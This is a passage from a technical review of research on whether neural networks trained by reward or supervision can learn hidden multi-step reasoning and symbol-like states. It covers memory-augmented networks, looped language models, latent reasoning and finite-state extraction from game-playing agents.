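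They acknowledge that the model can only use addresses it has some experience with and words it has learned to represent, and that it can't nest structures to arbitrary depth. The task only requires the network to store and retrieve words, so it tests binding but not whether the network can carry out a series of operations on what it has bound.

### Learning where to read and write

The Neural Turing Machine, which Graves and colleagues introduced in 2014, is a network with an external memory. It reads and writes a little of every memory cell at once, so backpropagation can train it, but each step gets slower as the memory grows. In *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) built a version that visits one location at a time. Backpropagation cannot train the all-or-nothing choice of location, so they used reinforcement learning for it.

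An LSTM controller operates three tapes: one for input, one for memory and one for output. At each step, it reads the input and memory tapes around its current position on each. It can move each position one place left or right, or leave it in place. It can also write the next symbol of its answer on the output tape.

Reward taught the controller where to move and when to answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct symbol, so a probability of 90% scored −0.11 and one of 10% scored −2.30. The training method, Reinforce, is a policy gradient, meaning that it directly adjusts the probability of each action:

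change in weights = learning rate × (later score − expected score) × gradient of log p(action).

If the controller moves left and then scores −1 where it expected −3, the difference of +2 makes moving left more likely in similar situations. Backpropagation used the correct answer to teach the controller what to write in memory and on the output tape. The agent received far more guidance than one that learns only whether it has reached a goal.

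The five tasks used 30 different symbols. The controller had to copy a sequence, remove repetitions from it, reverse it, copy it two or three times, or reverse it while moving only forwards along the input. The last task is the most relevant to thinking. The controller must first go to the end of the input without answering, storing each symbol, and then work back through its memory. During the second half, it gets nothing new from the input tape, and each step depends on what it reads from memory. If the memory counts as part of the agent, this is a useful multi-step internal transition, and the agent learned through reward to make the movements that produce it.

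A plain LSTM controller learned only to copy and to remove repetitions. For the other three tasks, Zaremba and Sutskever had to add a path that carried symbols straight from the input to memory and from memory to the output. The added path suits tasks that rearrange symbols, but they admit it would not help with many others.

The controller also needed a curriculum. Without one, it could solve the tasks only for sequences of about five symbols. The curriculum began with short sequences and added longer ones only when the controller was getting more than 80% of the symbols right, and at most once every 100 updates, because faster increases made learning fail. Some of the hardest problems had to be included throughout training. Training also required several techniques to make the reward signal less noisy.

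A controller that had learned to copy could copy sequences of any length. But copying with these tapes requires only repeatedly reading a symbol, writing it and moving on. The system failed to learn to add long numbers. It learned to sort reasonably well, but with an improvised method that relied heavily on the LSTM's hidden state instead of the memory tape.

Like Siegelmann and Sontag's network, the design can in principle compute anything a computer can, but again this is little evidence of what it will learn. Later that year, *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (2015) also used discrete tapes but replaced Reinforce with a modified form of Q-learning, which learns the Q-values described earlier. It describes discrete tapes as harder to train than continuous ones, for the same reason.

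### Hiding the contents from the rule

A tape lets the controller store symbols, but the controller still receives each one as input and can learn responses tied to particular symbols. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) prevented this in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* by never giving the controller the items as input. Their Emergent Symbol Binding Network has a memory with two columns. One holds lists of features that a separate network extracts from images, and the other holds labels that the controller generates.

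Suppose the network receives images of a star, a moon and another star. When the first star arrives, the memory is empty, and the controller stores a first label next to the star. When the moon arrives, the memory searches for the closest earlier image. The star is the only one stored, so the memory returns the first label, but with low confidence, and the controller stores a second label next to the moon. When the second star arrives, the memory returns the first label with high confidence.

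The controller receives only "first label, poor match" followed by "first label, good match". It would receive much the same for a tree, a lamp and a tree, so a rule it learns from stars and moons applies immediately to trees and lamps. If the third image were another moon, the memory would return the second label instead.

Webb and colleagues tested the network on 100 images of written characters. In the first task, it had to judge whether two images were the same. In the second, it saw a pair that was either the same or different and had to choose another pair with the same relation. In the third, it saw three images in one row and had to find the one missing from the next. In the fourth, it had to continue a pattern such as ABA with new images. In the hardest version, the researchers trained it on just two to five of the images and tested it on the rest:

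| Task | Images in training | Symbol binding network | Transformer | Neural Turing Machine | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 2 | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.3% | 50% |
| Same relation | 5 | 95.0% | 79.8% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Missing image | 5 | 99.7% | 32.1% | 34.0% | 25% |
| Continue the pattern | 5 | 99.2% | 67.1% | 64.9% | 25% |

In the first task, the network trained on only two images, which allow just four different problems, yet it generalised perfectly to the other 98 images. It also learned in 100 to 200 updates, while the other networks needed thousands or more.

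Further tests support this explanation. The controller produced much the same labels for new images as for training images, so it was reusing them regardless of content. When the researchers removed the confidence signal, the network did worse on the first two tasks, which depend on how good a match is, but not on the last two, which require only the best match. Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020), in *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, add that the Neural Turing Machine in their comparison used the same method of searching memory by content. They conclude that the separation into two columns probably made the difference.

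The network needed both the separation and a step that rescales the image features within each problem. Without this step, it stayed at 50% in the first task and, with five training images, fell to 51% in the second. The step subtracts the average features of the images in the problem. Two identical images are therefore reduced to zero, whatever they show, so the step already partly identifies them as the same. But the rival networks in the table also used this step, so it does not explain why they did so much worse.

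The labels are reusable, as a symbol must be, but they are lists of 256 continuous numbers, and Webb and colleagues do not show that the labels are discrete. They acknowledge that separating the controller from the images so strictly may limit what the network can learn. A controller that never receives the images would have difficulty applying a rule like "if the first item is a star, reverse the order", because the rule depends on what the item is.

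The researchers trained the whole network by backpropagation, using the correct answer to each problem rather than a reward. The experiment shows that a built-in separation can help generalisation, but not whether an agent would learn to use one by trial and error. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, later reviewed a family of models that take this approach and proposed them as a possible account of how people learn abstract concepts from limited experience.

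### Whose solution is it?

In each of these designs, people had solved part of the problem before learning began. A network with a separate stripe for the patient and an address that can refer to any word mainly has to learn when to store and when to retrieve. If a controller doesn't receive the items as input, any rule it learns has to ignore them. A sceptic can fairly say that much of the generalisation comes from the built-in structure and that learning only supplied the details.

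Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could be the hardware that runs a symbolic system, but say that the symbolic system would then explain the thinking. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for anyone who hopes to do without symbols. If networks cannot explain systematic thought, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a symbolic system, they are not an alternative to one.

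An engineer can ignore the dilemma, since an agent that implements a symbolic system still processes symbols. It matters more for Shibata's question of how much can emerge without anyone designing it in.

Kriete and colleagues reply that brains also have built-in structure. The real prefrontal cortex contains stripe-like groups of neurons that connect to separate regions of the basal ganglia. They suggest that genes determine this general layout and that experience determines what each part does. They also think the address connections, which they wired by hand, could plausibly develop through learning in a richer environment, but they did not test this.

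That answers the charge of cheating well, because no animal starts as a general-purpose network and learns everything from reward. It is weaker support for any particular design, because the anatomy is compatible with stripes that store addresses but does not show that they do. Human thought is not perfectly systematic either, which Kriete and colleagues count in favour of a mechanism that has to learn. In *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues list what full systematicity would require, including processes that operate on form and ignore content. Webb's controller meets that requirement almost completely, so it may be a poor model of people, whose reasoning often depends on content.

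The distinction between built-in and learned structure is also less sharp than either side suggests. The Sokoban agent learned to plan, but its designers had laid out its hidden state like the board. A plain recurrent network did worse but still solved most levels, so the layout helped but wasn't necessary.

The same may be true of binding. Webb and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues in which a Neural Turing Machine applied learned structure to new items after training on a dense enough sample of the possible items. In Webb and colleagues' own experiments, the Neural Turing Machine failed with five images but did well on several tasks with 50. A built-in mechanism thus greatly reduces how much experience a network needs. That does not make the mechanism necessary, and there is later evidence that symbol-like states can arise without built-in structure. The reduction should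 matter most to an agent that learns from occasional rewards, but none of the three designs learned from reward alone.

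## Can reward alone train a long chain of hidden steps?

The Sokoban agent learned from reward alone, but it ran only three internal ticks between moves. A longer chain is harder to train because the error signal has to remain usable after passing back through every step, and training has to improve many internal choices using one reward at the end. If these obstacles explain why Shibata's agents did not learn to think, the remedy is a better learning method. Otherwise, the cause must lie in the tasks or in what the agents started with.

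### How error signals vanish and explode

To train an early step, BPTT works out how a small change in the hidden state at that step would have altered the final error. For the single unit h' = tanh(wh), a small change in h reaches h' multiplied by

w × (1 − h'²).

Each further step back multiplies the error signal by another factor. If each factor is 0.9, a change made 50 steps back keeps only 0.9^50, or about 0.005, of its effect. The error signal vanishes, and the early steps get almost no training. If each factor is 1.1, the effect is multiplied by 1.1^50, or about 117, and the signal explodes.

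The unit with w = 2 loses much more of the error signal. Near 0.96, each step multiplies the signal by about a sixth, so less than one part in 7,000 remains after five steps. This loss comes from the same pull that protects the stored bit.

In a larger network, each factor is a table called a Jacobian, which holds the effect of every number in the old hidden state on every number in the new one. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, trace both failures to the product of these tables. The signal that reaches back k steps is

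∂L/∂h(t−k) = ∂L/∂h(t) × J(t) × J(t−1) × … × J(t−k+1),

where L is the error at step t and J(t) is the Jacobian of that step. The product can shrink changes in one direction and magnify them in another.

Gating partly solves this problem. An LSTM has memory cells, and a gate f between 0 and 1 controls how much of its old content each cell keeps. Along this path, each step multiplies the signal by f, so with f at 0.99, about 60% of the signal survives 50 steps. But a cell with f near 1 mostly copies its old content, which helps the network remember more than it helps it compute the next step. Memory cells are also not essential. When Anokhin and colleagues removed them from their Sokoban agents and fed the final state back into the first layer, the recurrent agents still needed fewer layers than the non-recurrent ones.

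Designers can also choose starting weights that nearly preserve the hidden state, as Shibata did with w close to 1. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) recommends starting with many Lyapunov exponents near zero, because these exponents also determine how fast error signals grow or fade. The state can still change at every step. A rotation, for example, moves the state but preserves all distances, so error signals neither grow nor shrink. However, a rotation does not correct deviations in the state, which a reliable chain must do, and each correction shrinks the error signal in the corrected direction. A network that is both reliable and trainable must therefore correct deviations in some directions and preserve the information that later steps need in others.

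Truncation stops the error signal after a fixed number of steps. This saves memory and limits exploding gradients, but with a cutoff of 20 steps, a hidden state 50 steps back gets no credit.

### Why chaos makes this worse

With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1, an error signal sent back through 140 steps grows about a millionfold. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that such growth is inevitable in all popular recurrent networks, including LSTMs, once the hidden state settles into a chaotic pattern.

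An exploding gradient can be mathematically correct and still useless. Metz and colleagues illustrate this with an error that depends on one adjustable number x:

0.1 × sin(ωx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1.

This is a wide bowl covered in ripples, and ω sets how closely the ripples are packed. The ripples never change the error by more than 0.1 in either direction. But if ω is 1,000, their slope reaches 32, while the bowl's slope at x = 5 is only 0.1. A method that follows the local slope therefore gets almost no information about the bowl.

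The same thing happened when Metz and colleagues differentiated through a simulation of a walking robot. The error changed smoothly with the controller's weights over a few steps but became jagged over more steps. Averaging over random runs smoothed the error, but the noise in the gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps. Cutting that noise tenfold by averaging takes a hundred times as many runs.

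Changing the weights at random and comparing the results can work better than using the gradient. The noise in this estimate does not explode, but the method works poorly with many weights. Dynamic RL also avoids the backward pass, at least for the actor. *No-propagate algorithm for linear responses of random chaotic systems* (2023) offers a third method, which has to assume noise at every layer, and observes that designers typically avoid chaos because backpropagation fails in chaotic systems.

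Shibata can therefore argue that the standard training method has led researchers to avoid the dynamics he wants. But starting from strong chaos makes that method much less reliable, if not unusable. His most successful conventional agent kept its exponent close to zero, where error signals last longest.

### One reward for many choices

A policy gradient can avoid the long product if each internal step is a random choice, but its gradient estimates are noisy. Zaremba and Sutskever used one for movements along a tape.

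Suppose an agent makes 50 internal yes-or-no choices at even odds, and only one of them determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. The expected reward is 0.5. Leaving aside the learning rate, each episode pushes the choice that matters by 0.25 in the right direction and each of the other 49 by 0.25 in a random direction. Together, the random pushes have a size of √49 × 0.25 = 1.75, seven times the useful one. The agent must average the pushes from 49 episodes to bring the random part down to the size of the useful one. With 500 choices, it would need 499 episodes.

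If the agent is rewarded only when every choice is right, it may have nothing to learn from. An agent with even odds on each of ten choices gets them all right only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

A critic can help, but it first has to learn which hidden states are promising, and it learns this from the same rewards. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes another remedy, used for reasoning written as text, in which the model returns to an intermediate step, tries several continuations and compares their rewards. This worked better than spreading one reward evenly over the whole answer, provided the model picked the step where it had gone wrong. Researchers could do the same with a hidden chain by saving its state, though locating the faulty step would be harder.

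### Hidden loops trained on correct answers

Supervised learning gives a much richer signal than reward, because the network learns from the correct answer and not just from a score. In 2016, Alex Graves introduced adaptive computation time, an early method for training hidden loops. A recurrent network repeats its computation on one input and produces a halting probability each time. It stops when these probabilities add up to about 1, and its answer is the average of its outputs, weighted by the probabilities. This gives each pass its own direct link to the error, and a "ponder cost" discourages unnecessary passes. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) instead trains a looped network on its final output alone, and keeps it stable with a gate biased towards leaving the state unchanged.

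Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, applied looping to a large language model. The model needed no special reasoning data, and it reasoned much better when it ran more loops at test time. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that this model has 3.5 billion parameters and runs at most 50 loops. The same paper notes that every loop adds a full pass through the shared layers and, in standard implementations, more stored data.

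Ouro, a pair of looped models from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, learns from an error at every loop. After loop t, a gate gives a probability λ(t) of stopping there, so the chance of stopping at exactly that loop is

p(t) = λ(t) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(t−1)).

If λ is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the model stops there with probability 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, and the fourth loop gets the remaining 0.2. The training loss is

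sum over loops of p(t) × error(t) − β × entropy of p.

Entropy measures how evenly p is spread, and β sets the strength of the entropy term. Without this term, the gate learns to always use the last loop. Later loops predict slightly better, so they get more weight, which gives them more training and improves their predictions further.

Even with these direct errors, training became unstable at eight loops. Zhu and colleagues suspect that small disturbances grew as gradients passed through the loops, and they reduced the number of loops to four. The larger model has 48 layers, so four loops still run 192 layers in sequence. The finished models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models of about 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. In controlled experiments, looping helped a model combine facts but not store more of them.

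Much smaller networks can also learn from looping. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025 has 27 million parameters and learned Sudoku, mazes and the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids, from about 1,000 examples. It uses two networks that update at different speeds. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced them with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model. It repeatedly updates a low-level state z_L, then uses the result to update a high-level state z_H:

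z_L ← f(z_L, z_H + puzzle), several times,

z_H ← f(z_H, z_L).

With only 7 million parameters, it solved 45% of the first ARC-AGI set and 8% of the harder second. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) gives 40.3% on the first set for the original model, so the two separate networks were evidently unnecessary. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that later analyses also attribute most of the original model's gains to recurrence rather than its hierarchy.

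Recurrent networks can therefore learn useful hidden computations of considerable length when researchers supply the answers. Reward has a harder job.

### Rewarding the loops of Ouro

Zhu and colleagues tried to improve Ouro further by reward, after supervised training on 8.3 million examples. One of their methods was GRPO, in which a model answers each problem several times and learns from how each answer compares with the rest of the group:

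advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If one of four answers is right, it gets an advantage of about +1.73, and the others each get about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing.

Zhu and colleagues' fast software for generating answers could not handle a varying number of loops, so in their first attempt they generated every word with four loops but computed the update as if the model had stopped earlier. Performance did not improve. They then used four loops for both, and training ran normally, but the model still did not improve. They think that such small models may have had little room for improvement after so much supervised training, so the result is weak evidence against reward itself.

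Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, blame the way GRPO assigns credit. It adjusts only the probability of a word after the last loop, so the earlier loops learn only through backpropagation. Ouro can turn its state after any loop into a prediction, so they replaced log p(word after the last loop) with

sum over loops of (weight of loop) × log p(word after that loop).

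Across five mathematics tests, the larger Ouro model averaged 38.8% before reward training, 42.5% after GRPO and 51.2% after a method that gives direct credit to each loop. The gain over GRPO suggests that direct credit helps. But GRPO also improved the model, contrary to what Zhu and colleagues found, so the credit problem does not explain why their attempts failed.

The tests by Williams and Tureci also limited answers to 3,072 tokens (words or parts of words). On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the same model scored 64.7% when Zhu and colleagues tested it. In Williams and Tureci's tests, it scored 13.3% before reward training and 33.3% after training with their method. Their method made the model write shorter solutions, so some of the gain probably came from finishing within the limit.

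This method also pushes every loop towards predicting the word the model will finally produce. That suits gradual refinement of an answer, but it could hinder a chain in which an early state has to hold an intermediate result that looks nothing like the answer.

Other researchers have also made the reward denser. Williams and Tureci describe a 2025 method by Ren in which an outside language model scores the decoded state at each depth of Geiping's model. This raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, by 4.27 points. *LoopRPT* (2026) rewards each loop by comparison with a slowly changing copy of the model. These results support the view that a single final reward trains hidden steps poorly, but denser rewards bring back some of the guidance that supervision provides.

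### Turning hidden steps into choices

Ouro still writes out its reasoning, looping before each word. Other researchers have tried latent reasoning, which replaces the written steps with hidden ones. In Coconut, a 2024 method, a language model feeds its hidden state back as the next input. The model learns by imitating written reasoning, and BPTT through the whole chain limited it to six hidden steps. Reward training faces an additional problem because the hidden steps contain no random choice for a policy gradient to adjust.

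Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried feeding raw hidden states to a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had never learned to use them. It produced nonsense and earned no reward. Their solution was to keep choosing a word at every step and mix in some hidden information:

next input = a × word + √(1 − a²) × mixture.

The mixture is an average of the input vectors of all words, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, and a further gate scales it. At a = 0.99, a typical value at the start of training, the mixture has a weight of at most 0.14. The model therefore started close to ordinary written reasoning, and reward gradually increased the mixture's share. Training with the mixture alone went well for a few hundred steps before rewards collapsed.

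Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, found a way to use mixtures without choosing words. They added random noise to each mixture, which made every step a random choice with a known probability:

log probability = −(distance between noisy and clean mixture)² / (2σ²) + constant,

where σ is the size of the noise. If the final answer is right, training moves the clean mixture towards the noisy version the model happened to use. This needs no examples of written reasoning and little extra computation, so the chains could run to 128 steps on easy problems and 512 on harder ones. But each step still passes through the model's vocabulary, which narrows what it can carry. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) adds that reasoning with such mixtures can degrade or become repetitive when they fall outside the range a model is used to.

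In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, You, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reward to train chains of full hidden states. The models had already learned latent reasoning by imitation, through Coconut or a related method called CODI. The randomness came from dropout, which switched off a random tenth of the network's units. They ran each step four times to estimate the average next state and its spread, and used these to calculate a probability much as Butt and colleagues did. The model also learned when to stop, with a limit of 12 steps. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) uses dropout in a similar way, and reuses the same pattern of disabled units when it computes the update.

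In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the hidden steps deterministic. Their model chooses only when to enter and leave a hidden block in the middle of its written reasoning. In *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2026), separate controllers trained by reward choose how many times to refine a hidden state and in which direction.

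### How much the hidden steps gain

All four of the methods with known lengths and scores did slightly better on GSM8K than a comparable model that reasoned in text:

| Work | Starting model | Hidden steps in a row | With hidden steps | Text only | Text model's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | None without a word | 84.5% | 83.4% | Reward |
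| Butt and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Up to 128 | 77.2% | 75.9% | Reward |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion, after CODI | Up to 12 | 55.3% | 54.1% | Imitation |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion, after imitation | At least 4 | 89.2% | 88.6% | Imitation |

The differences are small, and only the first two compare hidden reasoning with text reasoning that had also been through reward training.

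Yue and colleagues' result did not hold for another model. When You and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with the same method, it scored 33.3% on GSM8K, below both the 37.3% it had scored without training and the 45.6% it reached with GRPO on text.

Butt and colleagues got their best results by training with mixtures and then letting the model write ordinary words in the test, as the table shows. The hidden chain therefore helped during training, but the model did not need it to solve problems. On harder problems, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 44.5% after training with mixtures and 49.1% after training with words. With 32 attempts at each problem, it did better after training with mixtures, solving 82.2% against 78.7%, but the untrained model already solved 82.0%. Training with mixtures mostly preserved the variety that training with words reduced. In tests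 by You and colleagues on the smaller Llama model, even this advantage disappeared.

You et al. improved the average accuracy of their four starting models by only 0.1 to 2.7 points. The gains were larger when the models had eight attempts, reaching 12 points on one test. Successive hidden states became more distinct, and harder problems tended to get longer chains, though the correlation was only about 0.3. One model used nearly all 12 steps on almost every problem, so it had hardly learned when to stop. Reward also trained the wording of the answers, and the new models could take twice as many steps as the originals, so better hidden transitions may not account for the whole gain.

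In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, reward raised accuracy on a harder test, MATH-500, from 66.7% to 79.3%, about level with the text model's 80.6%. The true gain may be smaller, because they also report 66.7% and 79.3% as the accuracy on only the problems where the model used hidden steps, and they report 72.6% overall for a representative run. The model still wrote about 1,700 tokens per problem.

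The researchers found that the model would have left its hidden blocks after the first step if they had not forced it to stay for four, and the useful work seemed to happen in a single transition. On problems the model had used hidden steps to solve, replacing the hidden states with zeros cut accuracy from 100% to 33%, but replacing them with random numbers of similar size cut it only to about 90%. The exact content of the states therefore mattered in few of these problems. Training truncated gradients completely, passing none through the hidden steps, which saved memory but gave reward little chance to make that content matter more.

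### What reward had to start from

In games, agents that started from random weights have learned hidden computation from reward. The DRC learned to use three ticks per move, and the looped agent of Rusch and colleagues ran up to 16 passes. When an agent spreads its planning over many moves, the critic gets feedback after every move, so it assigns credit over a shorter stretch. But new observations then also drive the chain of steps.

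In the language models, reward training always started from an ability the model already had. The models that produced chains of 12 full hidden states had first learned to form such states by imitation. The models that produced chains of up to 512 mixtures could already solve many of the problems in writing. Yue and colleagues gave a model hidden states it had never learned to use, so reward could not build on any existing skill in using them.

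This suggests that the starting point is the larger obstacle, as Hanna and Corrado would expect, although the methods that succeeded also differed in how they explored. The learning method still matters, since Williams and Tureci got better results from the same Ouro model by crediting every loop. Shibata's agents faced the hardest version of the problem, with untrained weights, occasional rewards and no examples to imitate. In these experiments, reward alone never trained a network to carry out a long chain of hidden steps, without new input, on a task it could not already partly solve.

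## Do learned internal states pass the tests for thinking and symbols?

Among agents trained only by reward, the DRC that plays Sokoban is the strongest candidate for having learned to think, because it forms a plan and improves it while the board stays the same. Whether this counts as thinking depends on the definition.

### The Sokoban agent against the three definitions

The agent meets the definition that Bush and colleagues proposed, and the evidence that its plans guide its actions has grown stronger. When Taufeeque and colleagues used probes to change the agent's planned movements in ordinary levels, they succeeded in at most 20.7% of cases. In their later study, they changed the path channels directly and succeeded in 53.2%. The rate would probably have been higher if they had left out the moments when the agent was pushing a box, because the channels for the agent's own movement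 have no effect then.

Under Hanna and Corrado's definition, the ordinary agent does not think, because it never chooses whether to run its ticks, and its pacing moves it around the board. The version that Taufeeque and colleagues retrained with an option to wait comes much closer to meeting the definition, because it selects waiting like any other action, and waiting does not change the board.

This version may have learned to wait at the start of a level out of habit, whether or not its plan needed work. Researchers could help settle this with the control that Jensen and colleagues used for rollouts, keeping the number of waits in each level the same but moving them to other steps. If the agent then solved fewer levels, that would be evidence that it had learned when to think.

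Shibata asks for state changes that are autonomous, rational and sometimes unexpected. The agent's changes are rational in a sense that Bush and colleagues could measure, because its plan improves with each tick. The agent may switch routes, but this is unexpected only to an observer, since the same board and hidden state always produce the same switch.

The DRC's autonomy is doubtful because the network receives the whole board again at every tick, whereas Shibata has in mind a person with closed eyes. This constant input cannot determine the order of the network's states, but it keeps supplying the positions of the walls. Taufeeque and colleagues found that some of the negative values that stop a path come straight from the encoded board, while others come from hidden-state channels that hold the positions of fixed objects. Without the board, the network would have to rely on what those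 channels had kept.

Taufeeque and colleagues have erased the agent's memory while leaving the board in place. The reverse experiment would decide the matter. Researchers would show the board for one step, replace it with a blank grid for the next five, and use probes to check whether the plan kept improving. If the plan survived without improving, that would show only memory. Failure by the existing agent would mean little, because the board has always been in its input and its training never required it to store it. A fairer test would train a new agent on levels where the board disappears at random moments. If that agent could still reroute a plan around a wall that was no longer in its input, the objection about autonomy would be much weaker.

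The agent's planning also serves only one task, putting boxes on targets. The agent has some flexibility within that task. Bush and colleagues show it forming plans on boards with extra boxes, with walls that appear and disappear, and even with the agent itself missing. Shibata's stated standard does not clearly require more than this, but people can use the same train of thought for a new purpose. Researchers could test for this ability by training an agent on several goals, showing it the same board with different goals, hiding the board, and seeing whether different chains of states follow.

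### Reading a machine out of a network

A plan can exist without symbols. A symbol must be discrete, among other requirements, but hidden states are lists of continuous numbers, so it is not obvious that they contain anything discrete.

One way to find out is to convert the network into a finite-state machine, which has a list of states, an output for each state, and a table giving the next state for each current state and input. In the parity task, for example, a network reads a string of bits and reports whether it has read an odd number of 1s. The machine for this task needs only two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged.

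Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained a plain recurrent network on this task. Its hidden states formed four clusters instead of two, one for each combination of the running answer and the last bit. The rules of the task determine how these states must follow one another:

| State (answer, last bit) | Output | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
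|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 0 | Even | Even, 0 | Odd, 1 |
| Even, 1 | Even | Even, 0 | Odd, 1 |
| Odd, 0 | Odd | Odd, 0 | Even, 1 |
| Odd, 1 | Odd | Odd, 0 | Even, 1 |

The two "even" rows have the same output and the same next states, so the network's later behaviour is the same whichever one it is in, and the rows merge into one state. The two "odd" rows merge in the same way, which leaves the two-state machine. For the string 1, 1, 0, 1, the machine passes through odd, even, even and odd.

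Most agents' hidden states do not fall into such clear clusters, so Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, make them discrete. They train a small network to convert each hidden state into a code whose units can only be −1, 0 or 1, and then to rebuild the hidden state from the code. They do the same for the features that the agent extracts from its observations. They insert both networks into the agent, so that everything it remembers or observes passes through a discrete code, and retrain it briefly if its performance has dropped. Finally, they run the agent, tabulate the transitions between codes, and merge equivalent states.

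The researchers tested the method on problems with known answers, using networks trained by imitation. In one problem, a network had to accept only strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes four states. With 16 units in the code, they recorded 316 different states, which merged into four. With eight units, the machine was right only 96% of the time and still had 115 states after merging, so a slightly faulty code can make a network look far more complicated than it is.

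### How little the Atari agents had to remember

Koul and colleagues then applied the method to agents that had learned six Atari games by reward. A code of 64 units has 3^64 possible values, so nothing in the method forced the machines to be small. The ranges below cover four code sizes:

| Game | States recorded | States after merging | Original score | Score of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
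| Pong | 373–383 | 3–4 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 26–49 | 24–33 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 100 | 97–100 |
| Breakout | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 773 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 |

Fourteen states amount to less than four bits of memory, and some of the machines used less than their size suggests. The smallest Pong machine had one state for each of its three actions, and the current screen alone determined the next state, so it used no memory. The Freeway agent moved up at every step. The figures for Breakout and Space Invaders are less reliable, because the machines played much worse than the original agents. In Breakout, for example, the machine did not press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board.

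Bowling is the most interesting case because its machine treated every screen as the same. It went through an opening sequence and then repeated a loop, passing through at least two dozen internal states. The agent learned this chain from reward, so a recurrent network can learn to move from one internal state to the next without being driven by new input. But each state also produced a move in the game, so reward could shape the chain move by move, and the chain is a fixed routine that does not depend on any problem.

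Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging states could hide what a machine was doing. One state of a merged Pong machine covered screens with nothing obvious in common, so it was hard to say what the state stood for. They therefore started from the unmerged machines and looked for decision points, states where the next state depends on the screen. They removed the branches at these points one by one and kept each change if the score held up.

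No decision points were left in any of the seven Atari games that Danesh and colleagues studied. One Space Invaders agent went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. The Pong agent had been choosing between loops based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, which didn't affect how to win the point. The researchers compare this to a driver who picks one of two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even.

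The games were deterministic, so the same moves always led to the same screens, and a memorised sequence was enough to win. On control tasks with some randomness, observations mattered. Two decision points remained for balancing a pole on a cart, and 184 of 195 remained in one machine for landing a spacecraft. On Atari games with randomness added, the machines consisted largely of separate sequences for separate episodes. The researchers suggest that the agents may store many fixed sequences and match each new screen to the nearest one, though the extraction method may also be at fault.

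The two studies show that the size of a machine is an ambiguous measure of memory. A Pong agent can win with three states if it uses the screen, or with a few hundred if it ignores the screen and tracks its place in a sequence of actions. Neither version needs to combine states or apply a rule to them, so having discrete states is weak evidence of symbols by itself. Deterministic Atari games are also a poor test for thinking, because an agent that can win by repeating a sequence gets no extra reward for anything more elaborate.

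### States that form without a discrete code

Koul and colleagues imposed the discrete code after training. Tani and Fukumura (1995), in *Embedding a Grammatical Description in Deterministic Chaos*, had already shown how discrete states could form within continuous ones. They used symbolic dynamics, a branch of mathematics that divides a system's possible states into regions and gives each region a symbol. As the system moves through these regions, it produces a string of symbols. The string repeats one symbol if the system settles, or a pattern if it cycles. A chaotic system can produce strings that look random but still obey a grammar, because some regions never follow others.

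Their network had no input and had to reproduce a sequence that repeated 1, then 0, then either 1 or 0 with equal probability. It learned from the correct sequence through BPTT, not from reward. The researchers trained it on stretches of only 12 symbols, because a chaotic network drifts away from a longer target even when its weights are ideal.

At first, the network settled at about 0.5 for every output. After 1,570 training steps, it suddenly began to cycle through 1, 0 and 0.5, which reduced its error as far as a three-step cycle could. Longer cycles appeared after about 12,000 steps, and chaos after about 15,100. By the end, its hidden state moved between three separate curves, which matched the three states of the process that generated the sequence. The output was 1 on the first curve, 0 on the second, and anywhere in between on the third, where the researchers rounded it to 1 or 0.

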